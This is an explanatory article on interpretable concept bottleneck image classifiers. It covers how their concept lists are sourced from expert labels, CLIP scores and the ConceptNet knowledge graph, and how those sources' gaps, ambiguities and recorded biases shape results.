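# Where interpretable classifiers get their concepts: language models, knowledge graphs and learned concept banks

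## What a concept-based classifier is and why it needs a list of concepts

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one class out of a set, such as one of 200 bird species. Most current classifiers are neural networks that compute the class from pixels through millions of numerical operations, which a person can't read as reasons for the result. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier with a readable intermediate step: it scores the image on a list of properties, parts, materials or categories named in words, such as "red breast" or "four wheels", and computes the class from those scores alone. The named items are its concepts, and the full list is its concept bank.

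Researchers have asked experts for the list of concepts, looked it up in knowledge graphs (stores of facts such as "a dog has a tail"), prompted language models for it, and extracted it from networks that had already learned to classify. Interest in the question is recent. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models (CBMs), of which two date from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% of the papers deal only with images, but the same design works for text. For example, a classifier of restaurant reviews can score each review on "overpriced" before it predicts a negative opinion.

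### From image to class

Two formulas describe the standard model:

s = g(x)

y = Ws + b

Here x is the image and g is a neural network that turns it into s, a vector with one score per concept. The matrix W has one row per class and one column per concept, b holds one constant per class, and y is the resulting vector of class scores. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The second formula is the final layer, which is usually linear, as here, because a person can read a weighted sum term by term.

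Suppose a model has three concepts and two classes, and g gives a photograph the scores in the first row below (all numbers are invented).

| | red breast | black wings | hooked beak | constant b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score s | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Weight for "robin" | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight for "crow" | −2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score for "robin" is 3.0 × 0.9 − 1.0 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.1 + 0 = 2.4. The score for "crow" is −2.0 × 0.9 + 2.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The model predicts "robin", and we can see why from the robin sum, where the red breast added 2.7 and the wings subtracted 0.3.

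The same arithmetic lets a person correct the model. If the bird is a crow that only looks red in the sunset light, the user can set "red breast" to 0. The robin score drops to −0.3, the crow score rises to 1.3, and the answer changes without retraining. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which gave the design its name, calls such a correction an intervention. Both the explanation and the correction assume that the "red breast" score measures red breasts. They mislead if the score also reflects information about the class that its name does not cover, a fault known as leakage.

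Three concepts are easy to read, but real banks contain hundreds or thousands, and a sum of 4,000 small terms explains very little. Many CBMs therefore have a sparse final layer, in which most weights are exactly zero, like the weight of "hooked beak" for "robin" above. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, obtain sparsity with an elastic-net penalty, which adds a term for the size of the weights to the classification loss during training. Because this term depends almost entirely on the weights' absolute values, it pushes weights that contribute little to exactly zero. They set the penalty's strength so that each class keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights, which is about 0.7% of the weights with their largest bank.

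### Expert concepts and a label for every image

In 2009, before the name CBM existed, researchers built models for faces and animals that predicted attributes first and classes second, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the approach by turning a modern network into a CBM. They resized one of its layers to have one unit per concept and trained each unit to match a human label. This requires a training set in which every image is labeled with its class and a value for every concept.

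They compared three ways of training the two parts. In the independent version, the final layer learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately. In the sequential version, g learns first, and the final layer then learns from g's predictions, including the mistakes. The joint version trains both at once on a weighted sum of class errors and concept errors, so g's predictions can depart somewhat from the concept labels if that improves the classification.

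One of their two tasks was grading arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays. The concepts were clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, that radiologists had already assessed for each knee. The researchers kept ten of the eighteen signs and dropped the others because they hardly varied across the training data. On this task, the joint and sequential models made slightly smaller errors than a standard network.

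The other task used CUB, a dataset of bird photographs that has since become the standard test for CBMs. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species. They took the vocabulary from an online tool for identifying birds. It has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as the 15 options for belly colour. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, answered one question per group for every photograph, which produced about 330,000 answers, or 3.7 million yes-or-no labels.

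The words in CUB reflect birdwatching expertise, but most of the people who applied the labels were not birdwatchers. Koh and colleagues found the labels noisy, since one worker might call a belly red where another called it rufous. They took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. With these labels, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images and the other two about 24%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. All three got about 3% of the individual concepts wrong.

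That 3% looks better than it is, because after the vote all photographs of a species share one set of labels, whether or not the wing is visible. A model that recognises the species by any means can therefore reproduce the voted labels perfectly without using the beak or the wing. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the voted labels with the original per-image ones and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. The audit also trained classifiers on the per-image labels alone, without the photographs. The best of them named the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas reported accuracies for CBMs on CUB are commonly over 70%. The per-image labels are noisy, so 37.5% is a reference point and not a ceiling, but the gap is wide enough that the annotated attributes alone probably do not account for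 the accuracy of these models.

Even labels of this quality are impractical to collect for most tasks. ImageNet, a well-known general image dataset, has 1.28 million training images, and the bank that Oikarinen and colleagues use for it holds 4,505 concepts. Labelling every image on every concept would take about 5.8 billion judgements, roughly 1,600 times as many as CUB contains. Adding a concept later would mean going through all the images again. Medical tasks need fewer judgements, but each one takes a specialist's time. And as Knab and colleagues point out, for many tasks nobody knows the complete set of relevant concepts in advance, so it is unclear what the annotators should look for.

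### Scoring an image against any phrase

The labelling problem eased in 2021 with CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and texts in one vector space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet and the text that already accompanied them, so nobody had to label the images. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for texts, which produce vectors of the same length. Each training step compares every image in a batch of N with every one of their N texts, then raises the similarity of the N matching pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N pairs.

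The trained model can compare an image with any phrase, including phrases that nobody had in mind during training. If E_I is the image encoder, E_T the text encoder and t_j the phrase for concept j, the concept score is

s_j = cos(E_I(x), E_T(t_j)),

the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is close to 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Some authors standardise the result. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, for example, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation over the training data, which places an image's score relative to what is usual in the dataset.

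CBMs use these scores in two ways. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) feeds them more or less directly to the final layer. The text vector for "stripes" replaces a set of example images with and without stripes. The Label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues trains a different image network to reproduce CLIP's scores, so CLIP is no longer needed after training.

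Adding a concept now takes a line of text instead of a labelling campaign, so researchers are no longer limited to the concepts that annotators recorded. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), mentions three lists that different groups have paired with CLIP: terms from the knowledge graph ConceptNet, the 20,000 most common English words, and the output of the language model GPT-3.

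### Choosing the words and detecting what they name

A CBM can fail because the words chosen for its concepts are wrong or because it cannot detect what those words name. Knab and colleagues call the choice of words "concept semantics" and the detection "concept grounding", and they observe that earlier work often conflated the two. The distinction matters when comparing concept sources, since a weak detector can make a good list look bad.

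Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested how well models detect concepts when the vocabulary is fixed. They kept each dataset's own vocabulary, let several models label the training images, and compared the results with the human annotations. On CUB's 112 attributes, CLIP reached an average precision of 53% (how often a label it assigned was right) and a recall of 58% (how many of the true labels it recovered). Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase and draws a box around the matching object, reached 97% precision and 90% recall with the same words. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, CLIP reached only about 30% on both measures, even with plain concepts like "red" and "sphere". Debole and colleagues suspect that such pictures look too little like the photographs on the web. Yuksekgonul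 and colleagues note that CLIP is also less reliable on specialised terms like "blue-whitish veil", a sign that dermatologists look for in skin lesions.

The kind of labelling error matters as well as the amount. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that random mistakes can cancel out over a training set, while consistent ones do not. If the labelling model always assigns "sky" and "clouds" together, the classifier learns one concept that mixes the two, under both names. Using human labels from another dataset avoids this, but the same concept may look different in the new images.

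A correct score can also rest on the wrong evidence. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that correctly reports a lamp's shade while responding most strongly to the stem, and a cat's leg while responding to the background. A user who reads "shade" in the explanation couldn't tell that the model was responding mostly to the stem.

Concept detection can improve without any change to the list of concepts. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) had experts label a small part of the training images, then spread those labels to similar images in the vector space of a vision-language model such as CLIP. With as little as 1% of the data labelled, the concept scores were more accurate than those of CBMs that relied on the vision-language model alone. But better detection cannot make up for a poor list. Even a perfect detector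 for "has feathers" is useless for telling 200 bird species apart, because every photograph scores high.

Concept banks differ in when their concepts are named and whether the list can change. A fixed bank is complete before the classifier is trained and does not change afterwards. Expert lists, knowledge graphs and language models usually supply fixed banks. A learned bank consists of directions found in a network's own representations and named only afterwards. In a refined bank, concepts are added or removed depending on how well the classifier performs with them.

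### The recurring datasets

Five image datasets are common in this research, and Oikarinen and colleagues used all five. The last column gives the size of their concept bank for each dataset. The size grows roughly with the number of classes, but CUB's bank is smaller than this trend suggests because they asked the language model fewer questions about birds.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Concepts in the Label-free CBM |
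|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 | 128 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny photographs of everyday objects, plants and animals | 100 | 50,000 | 824 |
| CUB | Bird species, many of them hard to tell apart | 200 | about 5,900 | 211 |
| Places365 | Scenes, such as kitchens and mountains | 365 | over 1 million | 2,202 |
| ImageNet | Objects and animals of all kinds | 1,000 | 1.28 million | 4,505 |

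Of the five, only CUB comes with human concept labels, so studies that check concept scores against human judgement often use its bird photographs. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of these photographs also appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on part of the CUB test set.

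## Retrieving concepts from a knowledge graph

The Post-hoc CBM can take its concepts from ConceptNet, a free knowledge graph of everyday facts. It is called "post-hoc" because Yuksekgonul and colleagues start from an already trained network, leave it unchanged, and add concept scores and a final layer on top. With ConceptNet, the class names are enough to build the concept bank, so nobody has to list concepts or label images with them.

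*ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017) describes a graph in which over 21 million facts connect over 8 million words and phrases. Each fact is a triple such as (dog, HasA, tail), and its relation is usually one of 36 core types. Most relations have a direction, so swapping the two terms changes the meaning.

### Looking up a class name

Yuksekgonul and colleagues search ConceptNet for each class name and collect the terms linked to it by the relations HasA, IsA, PartOf, HasProperty and MadeOf. For example, "dog" is one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and the table lists some of the terms in ConceptNet's entries for "dogs" and the noun "dog".

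| Relation | How to read it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| HasA | a dog has … | claws, ears, tails, teeth, bad breath |
| IsA | a dog is a … | canine, domestic animal, mammal, pet, chap, artwork |
| PartOf | … is part of a dog | flag |
| HasProperty | a dog can be … | hairy, small, loyal, friendly, different from cats |
| MadeOf | a dog is made of … | nothing under the noun "dog" |

For "dog", HasA contributes mostly body parts, which suit an image classifier, but also bad breath, which a photograph can't show. HasProperty mixes appearance, such as "hairy", with character, such as "loyal", which is hardly visible in an image. The IsA terms differ in how much they narrow down the class. "Mammal" separates dogs from trucks but not from the cats, deer and horses in CIFAR-10, while "canine" fits no other class there and is nearly a synonym for "dog". "Chap" and "artwork" come from other senses of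 "dog", the first from slang for a man and the second probably from a painting by Goya.

PartOf runs from the part to the whole. ConceptNet's *Relations* page gives the example of a gearshift that is part of a car. To find the parts of a class, one therefore has to look up the triples that end in that class and take their start terms. For a dog, this yields only "flag", a name for the tail of some breeds. It works better for vehicles, and ConceptNet lists a bumper, a roof, a stabilizer bar and a tailgate as parts of a truck. MadeOf is also more useful for manufactured things, as in the triple (paper airplane, MadeOf, paper).

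Search results also depend on the exact form of the name. Speer and colleagues explain that since version 5.5, ConceptNet has stored inflected forms as separate terms, linked by a relation called FormOf. A search for "dog" that ignores this link would miss whatever contributors entered only under "dogs".

The five relations leave out much of what ConceptNet contains about dogs and trucks. They exclude CapableOf, and with it the triple (dog, CapableOf, bark), which more than 60 contributors support. They also exclude UsedFor, which would have added "hauling merchandise" for a semi truck. Neither omission matters much for still photographs, since barking is a sound and a purpose has no fixed appearance.

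AtLocation is different because places are visible. For "small dog", ConceptNet lists a yard, a basket, a lap and a dog show, among others. Such concepts could raise accuracy if the dogs in the photographs are often in yards, but the classifier would then recognise the yard and could fail on a dog in the snow. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do not explain why they chose these five relations, but leaving out AtLocation keeps many typical backgrounds out of the bank. The weights of their trained models show that some remain.

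### From a list of words to a prediction

The terms for all classes go into one bank, in which a term shared by several classes appears once. This gave Yuksekgonul and colleagues 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, 527 for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff. From COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes, they took 20 object classes that often appear with another object or surface, such as wine glasses with dining tables. The number of concepts per class varies widely, from about 5 for CIFAR-100 to 21 for CIFAR-10 and 41 for COCO-Stuff.

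CLIP's text encoder then turns each term into a vector c_j. The network underneath must be CLIP's image encoder, since image and text vectors are comparable only if they lie in the same space. If E_I(x) is the vector of image x, the score for concept j is

s_j = (E_I(x) · c_j) / ‖c_j‖²,

where the dot stands for the inner product and ‖c_j‖ is the length of the concept vector. The score states how many times c_j fits into the part of the image vector that points in its direction. With E_I(x) = (3, 4) and c_j = (2, 0), for instance, the inner product is 6, the squared length is 4 and the score is 1.5. If all vectors have length 1, the formula gives the same number as the cosine.

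Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe this step as a projection onto the subspace that the concept vectors span. However, the formula treats each vector separately, so it does not correct for overlap between concepts. "Canine" and "domestic dog" would have similar text vectors and therefore similar scores on every image. The final layer could then assign the weight to either.

That layer is the only part that needs training. With N concepts and K classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues choose the weights W and constants b that minimise

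average loss(Ws + b, y) + (λ / NK) · (α‖W‖₁ + (1 − α)‖W‖₂²),

where y is the correct class, ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and ‖W‖₂² is the sum of their squares. This is the elastic-net penalty that the Label-free CBM also uses, here with α set to 0.99. A larger λ gives a sparser and usually less accurate model, and on their code page Yuksekgonul and colleagues admit that finding a good balance can be tedious.

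The trained weights are the explanation. For the CIFAR-100 class "rose", the concepts with the largest weights include "flower", "thorns" and "red", which most people would accept as reasons. The results for COCO-Stuff are more mixed. The top five concepts for "spoon" are "eating utensil", "utensil", "cutlery", "crockery" and "flatware". Four of them are categories that contain spoons, so a user learns very little from them about what in the image led to the answer.

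For "hair drier", the top five concepts are "shower", "bathroom", "toiletry", "plumbing fixture" and "toilet". None describes a hair drier, and most relate to the room where one is used, even though the query excluded the AtLocation relation. Pooling allows this because the classifier can give a concept weight for one class even if it was retrieved for another. Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider this useful because the weights reveal that the model relies on context. But the weights can show this only when the bank contains a concept for that context.

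### How much of the gain comes from ConceptNet

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared this bank with one built from labelled images. The second bank contains 170 concepts, such as "dog", "snow", "stripes" and "blurriness", from Broden, a collection of images labelled for objects, settings, textures and image qualities. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier to separate 50 images that show it from 50 that do not, and used the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept vector.

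The table gives accuracy for the two CIFAR datasets. For COCO-Stuff, it gives mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks images for each class. The original model is a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. Some later papers quote figures from an earlier version of the paper, which differ from these.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.888 | 0.701 | 0.770 |
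| Post-hoc CBM, labelled concepts | 0.777 | 0.520 | 0.741 |
| Post-hoc CBM, ConceptNet and CLIP text vectors | 0.833 | 0.600 | 0.755 |
| Hybrid, ConceptNet and CLIP text vectors | 0.874 | 0.691 | 0.769 |

On all three datasets, the ConceptNet bank closes roughly half of the gap between the labelled bank and the original model. Not all of this gain can be credited to ConceptNet, because the concept vectors changed along with the concept names. The Broden vectors come from 100 images per concept, which may look different from CIFAR's tiny images. The ConceptNet vectors come from CLIP's text encoder, which OpenAI trained to match the image encoder being used.

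The ConceptNet banks are also larger, with 527 concepts on CIFAR-100 compared with 170 in the Broden bank. More directions preserve more of the information in the image vector, regardless of their names. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that even random directions can give competitive accuracy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't report a test that isolates the effect of the names, such as encoding the 170 Broden names with CLIP's text encoder and comparing banks of equal size.

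Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not use ConceptNet for birds or skin lesions. On CUB, they kept the 112 expert attributes and reached an accuracy of 0.588, against 0.612 for the original network. For skin lesions, they learned eight clinical signs from a separate set of labelled images. On the dataset that supplied the original network's training images, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one) was 0.947, against 0.963 for the original. On a second dataset, it was 0.736, against 0.821. They describe both results as matching the original model, which is hard to accept for the second dataset.

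### Deleting a concept from a class

An intervention corrects the model's prediction for one image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also wanted to correct the whole model by changing the weights in W. For example, if every table in the training photographs has a dog next to it, the model may give "dog" a positive weight for the class "table". A user who notices this can set the weight to zero without any new images.

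In ten such scenarios with the Broden bank, deleting the misleading concept raised average accuracy from 0.656 to 0.686. Also rescaling the remaining weights to make up for the lost one raised it to 0.750, while retraining on images from the test conditions gave 0.859.

In a second experiment, with a ConceptNet bank, 30 volunteers from machine learning saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. Without knowing what had gone wrong in training, they removed the ones they thought would hinder the model on new images. On average they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds, and accuracy on the affected class rose from 0.620 to 0.719. Deleting the same number at random lowered it to 0.604. Averaged over the nine scenarios, accuracy across all five classes rose only from about 0.80 to 0.82, because the benefit was largely confined to the affected class.

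### The residual predictor

When the bank lacks concepts that the task needs, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second predictor that bypasses the bank. The class scores of this hybrid model are

y = (Ws + b) + (W_r E_I(x) + b_r).

The first bracket is the finished Post-hoc CBM, which stays fixed. The second is the residual predictor, a linear layer that works directly on the image vector and learns to correct the first's errors. Adding it raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.600 to 0.691, just short of the original model's 0.701.

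The drawback is that named concepts no longer explain the whole of each class score. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the concepts gave 2.4 for "robin" and −0.5 for "crow". If the residual predictor adds −1.5 and 1.8, the totals become 0.9 and 1.3, and the model predicts "crow" even though "robin" has the higher concept score. A user who corrects the "red breast" score changes only the concepts' contribution to the total.

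Yuksekgonul and colleagues examined how often the residual predictor reverses the concept part's answer on the CIFAR datasets, using the labelled bank. It mostly changed answers in which the concept part had little confidence, and the changes corrected mistakes. This is good for accuracy, but it means the explanation is missing in the difficult cases. The nine-point rise on CIFAR-100 implies that the model gets at least 9% of the test images right only because of the residual predictor, which doesn't use named concepts.

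One can also learn almost nothing about the concept bank from the hybrid's accuracy. The scores s are a linear function of the image vector E_I(x), so both brackets and their sum are linear in it too. The original model on these datasets is a linear classifier on the same vector, so the residual predictor could in principle bring the hybrid up to the original's accuracy with any bank, even a useless one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the residual predictor may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and suggest that future work should limit it explicitly. They also note that one can drop it at any time and measure the accuracy of the concepts alone, which is the more informative figure.

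The residual predictor weakens editing for the same reason. Removing "dog" from the named weights doesn't remove the information about dogs from the image vector, which the residual predictor still receives. In the ten scenarios, deletion and rescaling improved the plain model by 0.093 and the hybrid by 0.058. In the volunteer study, however, the two models gained about equally, 0.099 and 0.094.

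### What an independent team could reproduce

In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments and wrote the code missing from the original release. They largely confirmed that the method preserves the accuracy of the original model and works without labelled concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recommend the study on their code page.

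The editing results did not replicate. In the controlled scenarios, deleting the misleading concept changed accuracy from 0.8637 to 0.8639, and rescaling did no better. When Midavaine and colleagues repeated the volunteer study, the participants' deletions lowered accuracy from 0.822 to 0.733, slightly below the 0.741 from random deletion. Even a procedure that picked the best available deletions by checking test accuracy reached only 0.747.

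Before any deletions, the models in the controlled experiments scored 0.656 in the original and 0.864 in the repetition. If dogs hardly mislead a model, deleting the concept "dog" can do little to improve it, so a difference in set-up may explain why the deletions had no effect in the repetition. It does not explain why the volunteers' choices reduced performance. The discrepancy is unresolved, and only the original experiments support the claim that users can repair these models by deleting concepts.

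Midavaine and colleagues also applied the method to sound, using an audio version of CLIP and concept names from collections of sound labels. On UrbanSound8K, a dataset of city noises, text-based concepts reached an accuracy of 0.558, against 0.613 for the original model and 0.411 for concepts learned from labelled examples. On ESC-50, which has 50 classes of environmental sounds, learned concepts did better than text-based ones, at 0.400 against 0.280, but both were far below the original model's 0.670. Adding the residual predictor to the text-based model left its accuracy at 0.280, so the predictor does not always recover lost accuracy.

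They also found that maps of the pixels contributing to a concept's score highlighted the entire object instead of the part that the concept names.

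## How the making of a graph decides which concepts it returns

ConceptNet's entry for "dog" ranges from tails and bad breath to "flag", "chap" and "artwork" because its maintainers merged several older collections made for different purposes. "Flag" and "chap" match entries in WordNet, a database of English word meanings compiled by linguists. "Artwork" probably comes from DBpedia, which extracts facts from the summary boxes in Wikipedia articles. Volunteers tend to mention tails and bad breath when asked to write about dogs.

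### The collections inside ConceptNet

ConceptNet began in 1999 as Open Mind Common Sense, a website where the MIT Media Lab asked volunteers for facts that everybody knows. By 2009, more than 16,000 people had contributed over 700,000 English facts, according to *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025). Its home page, *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, shows how a sentence becomes a triple. A contributor wrote "You can use an example to explain something", and the database stores this as (example, UsedFor, explain), together with the sentence, the contributor's user name and a weight. Some entries make no sense, such as (preserve, AtLocation, do what).

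The table lists the main collections in version 5.5.

| Collection | Who made it | What it mostly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Open Mind Common Sense | Volunteers on a website | Parts, uses, places and properties of everyday things |
| Verbosity and similar word games | Players | Word associations, also about parts and uses |
| Wiktionary | Volunteer editors of an online dictionary | Synonyms, antonyms, translations, related words |
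| WordNet | Linguists and lexicographers | Categories, synonyms, some parts |
| OpenCyc | The company Cycorp | A hierarchy of general categories |
| DBpedia | Software that extracts facts from Wikipedia | Facts about named things, such as paintings and cities |

Wiktionary supplies 18.1 million of the graph's 21 million triples, many of them about words in other languages. But Speer and colleagues credit the volunteers and the games with much of the graph's character. Their contributions include triples like (wheel, PartOf, car) and (car, UsedFor, driving), the kinds of facts a concept search needs most.

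In *TransOMCS*, Zhang, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) took the English part of ConceptNet 5.5 and kept only the relations from the original volunteer project, leaving out IsA and the vague RelatedTo. This left 207,407 triples, only about 1% of the graph. Crowd workers judged 92 of 100 randomly sampled triples plausible. Zhang and colleagues also mined a graph of 18.5 million triples from text, but only 56% of a sample passed the same test. The test did not check whether a property is visible, so "a dog can be loyal" would pass as easily as "a dog has a tail".

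### Common and rare words

Speer and colleagues observe that relations with a specific meaning tend to connect common words, while rarer words have more general relations such as Synonym and RelatedTo. The usual concept query ignores these two relations, so it may return nothing for a rare class name that is in ConceptNet.

*Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums* (2019) presents Quasimodo, a graph mined from questions that people ask in search engines and forums, and compares it with ConceptNet. In ConceptNet, 842,532 English terms have at least one triple, but only 41,331 (about 5%) still do when IsA, RelatedTo and the dictionary-style relations are excluded. Those 41,331 terms have 5.2 triples each on average, but the 50 most popular animals have about 37 each and the 50 most popular occupations about 30.

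The concept query includes IsA, so it can find a category for many of the other 95%, but often nothing else. Even for popular animals, it finds fewer facts than the count suggests, because the 37 include relations it skips, such as CapableOf. The classes of CIFAR-10, such as "dog", "horse" and "truck", are about as favourable as class names can be, so good results on them are a poor guide to how ConceptNet will do on a dataset with rarer names.

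### One spelling with several meanings

An entry in ConceptNet stands for a word or phrase in all its meanings. Speer and colleagues give the example of "lead", which has one main entry. They accept this because such entries are easy to match with ordinary text, which is just as ambiguous.

ImageNet has two classes named "crane", the bird and the machine. A search by class name returns the same list for both, mixing terms for birds with terms for machinery. Training can correct some of this. If photographs of building sites score low on "wading bird", training is unlikely to give that concept a positive weight for the machine in the final layer.

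An ambiguous concept is harder to repair. "Trunk" could enter the bank as a part of an elephant, a tree or a car. All three classes would then share one CLIP text vector for "trunk", and a user who read the word in an explanation would have to guess which kind of trunk the score measures.

ConceptNet has offered a partial remedy since version 5.7, released in 2019. An entry can have a sense label when the original collection provides one, as Speer (2021) explains on the project's blog. For example, one entry is for the noun "sense" in WordNet's topic area of communication. Labels from different collections can overlap because the collections don't share a list of word senses, and Speer has never seen one that everyone accepts.

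Facts first written as plain sentences usually have no sense label. Restricting concept retrieval to labelled entries would therefore keep WordNet's categories but lose most of the parts and properties that volunteers contributed.

### Class names without an entry

ConceptNet contains many phrases. Most of the 267,364 distinct terms in Open Mind Common Sense have more than one word, such as "door knob". But a lookup succeeds only if someone has entered the exact phrase that the dataset uses as a class name. In *ConceptNet in Context*, a talk for developers of question-answering systems, Speer (2020) advises them not to assume that the graph is complete and to allow for inexact matches. Speer also warns that the graph may contain only one fact about a topic, and that this fact may be wrong.

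One workaround for a name missing from the graph is to shorten it. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) uses ConceptNet to help decide whether one sentence follows from another, and replaces "winter hat" with "hat" when the longer phrase has no match. This loses little information for that task, but in fine-grained classification it removes the words that distinguish the classes. CUB has more than a dozen species whose names end in "sparrow", and shortening their names to that word would give them all the same concepts.

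The same system keeps only the 64 best neighbours of any entry, so that a very common word like "man" doesn't flood the results. A concept search needs a similar limit for any class with a very long entry, or that class's terms will dominate the bank.

ConceptNet also covers specialist subjects thinly. In the 2020 talk, Speer cites a test on elementary science questions in which ConceptNet did not improve the baseline system, but a graph made for science did.

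### Facts that nobody entered

A fact may also be missing because people find it too obvious to state, or because they see it without ever putting it into words. Speer argues that very obvious statements are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. Open Mind Common Sense tried to get around this by asking people directly, and the ears, tails and teeth in the entry for "dog" suggest that it partly worked.

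Yatskar, Ordonez and Farhadi (2016), in *Stating the Obvious*, tested how many visual facts ConceptNet contained. They used 300,000 photographs in which annotators had outlined objects of 80 kinds. Their software derived relations, such as a bed holding a dog, from the positions of the outlines and ranked them by how much more often each combination occurred than chance would predict. Only 4 of the top 100 appeared in any form among ConceptNet's AtLocation triples.

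This is strong evidence of a gap, but only for spatial relations. The usual concept query skips AtLocation anyway, and Yatskar and colleagues used an older version of the graph. Their ranking also favours distinctive combinations, such as broccoli on a pizza, which people may omit because they never think of them rather than because they are obvious. The test does not measure how many parts and colours are missing.

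Quasimodo provides indirect evidence about those. It has 39,710 triples for the 50 popular animals, while ConceptNet has 1,841 after IsA and the general relations are removed. Many of Quasimodo's triples are wrong or repeat others, as "hamsters are cute pets" repeats "hamsters are cute". But even if nine out of ten were useless, it would still have about twice as many facts about these animals as ConceptNet. People's questions about common animals evidently cover much more than volunteers entered, although many of the extra facts concern behaviour, which a photograph may not show.

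### Filtering and upkeep

ConceptNet's maintainers have also removed material. In the game Verbosity, one player describes a secret word by completing sentences, and a partner tries to guess it. A clue can lead to the right guess without being true, so ConceptNet's build process uses rules of thumb to discard bad answers from the game. According to Speer's notes on version 5.8, it also discards the input of a few unhelpful contributors to Open Mind Common Sense.

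ConceptNet 5.8, from 2020, extended the filtering to offensive links from Wiktionary. A dictionary can warn readers about a slur it defines, but ConceptNet reduced the definition to a link between the slur and an ordinary word, so a search for the ordinary word could return a list of hateful synonyms. The software now excludes definitions that Wiktionary labels as offensive, archaic or obsolete. A manual blocklist covers cases that Wiktionary labels inconsistently. Speer checked many of the results, but only in English, and acknowledges not having looked at everything.

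The standard concept query mostly avoided these links because it ignores Synonym and RelatedTo. But someone who wants more concepts for a rare class might add those two relations, and would then depend on the filter.

The same release updated the French and German Wiktionary data from 2016 to 2020 but left the English data unchanged. Wiktionary's editors had changed the format of their pages during the previous year, and ConceptNet's software could no longer process the English edition. The advice on ConceptNet's home page is to add missing terms to Wiktionary so that a future version can include them, but additions to the English edition could not be included until someone rewrote the software.

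The project's blog has no announcement of a later data release. In its last post, from April 2021, Speer was leaving Luminoso, the company behind the site, and could no longer update the copy there, but promised that ConceptNet would continue. ConceptNet's documentation page dates from the following month. The code is hosted under the commonsense account on GitHub, where a change to the main program is listed for January 2023. Researchers still use the graph in 2026, and the study that shortened "winter hat" to "hat" used the even older version 5.7.

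A downloaded copy of ConceptNet is a better basis for a concept bank than its website or API. Before version 5.7, shortcuts in the database caused some queries to return mostly results beginning with "a" or "b", so anyone who retrieved concepts then may have missed much of an entry without noticing. A download also works when the website is offline, and ConceptNet (2020), an archived copy of version 5.8, lets others repeat the search on the same data.

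### Prejudice recorded as common sense

Some contributors entered prejudices as facts. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from the ConceptNet triple (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest). The researchers collected more than 100,000 triples from version 5.7 that mention one of 329 groups, defined by origin, gender, religion or profession. They turned each triple into a sentence and hid the group's name. Two programs then classified each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, one by the sentiment of the wording and the other by how the sentence presents the group, which the researchers call regard.

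In ConceptNet, 4.5% of the triples were positive or negative in sentiment, and 3.4% in regard. In GenericsKB, a collection of general statements from websites, the shares were 36.5% and 38.6%. Although ConceptNet's averages were low, groups differed widely, and for some groups the share of triples with negative regard reached 17%.

These percentages are rough. Mehrabi and colleagues had crowd workers label 3,000 of the ConceptNet statements. The sentiment program found only 26% of the statements that the workers considered prejudiced, and the workers agreed with 53% of the statements it flagged. The regard program found 70%, and the workers agreed with 34% of the statements it flagged. Sentiment therefore flagged about half as many statements as the workers did, and regard about twice as many.

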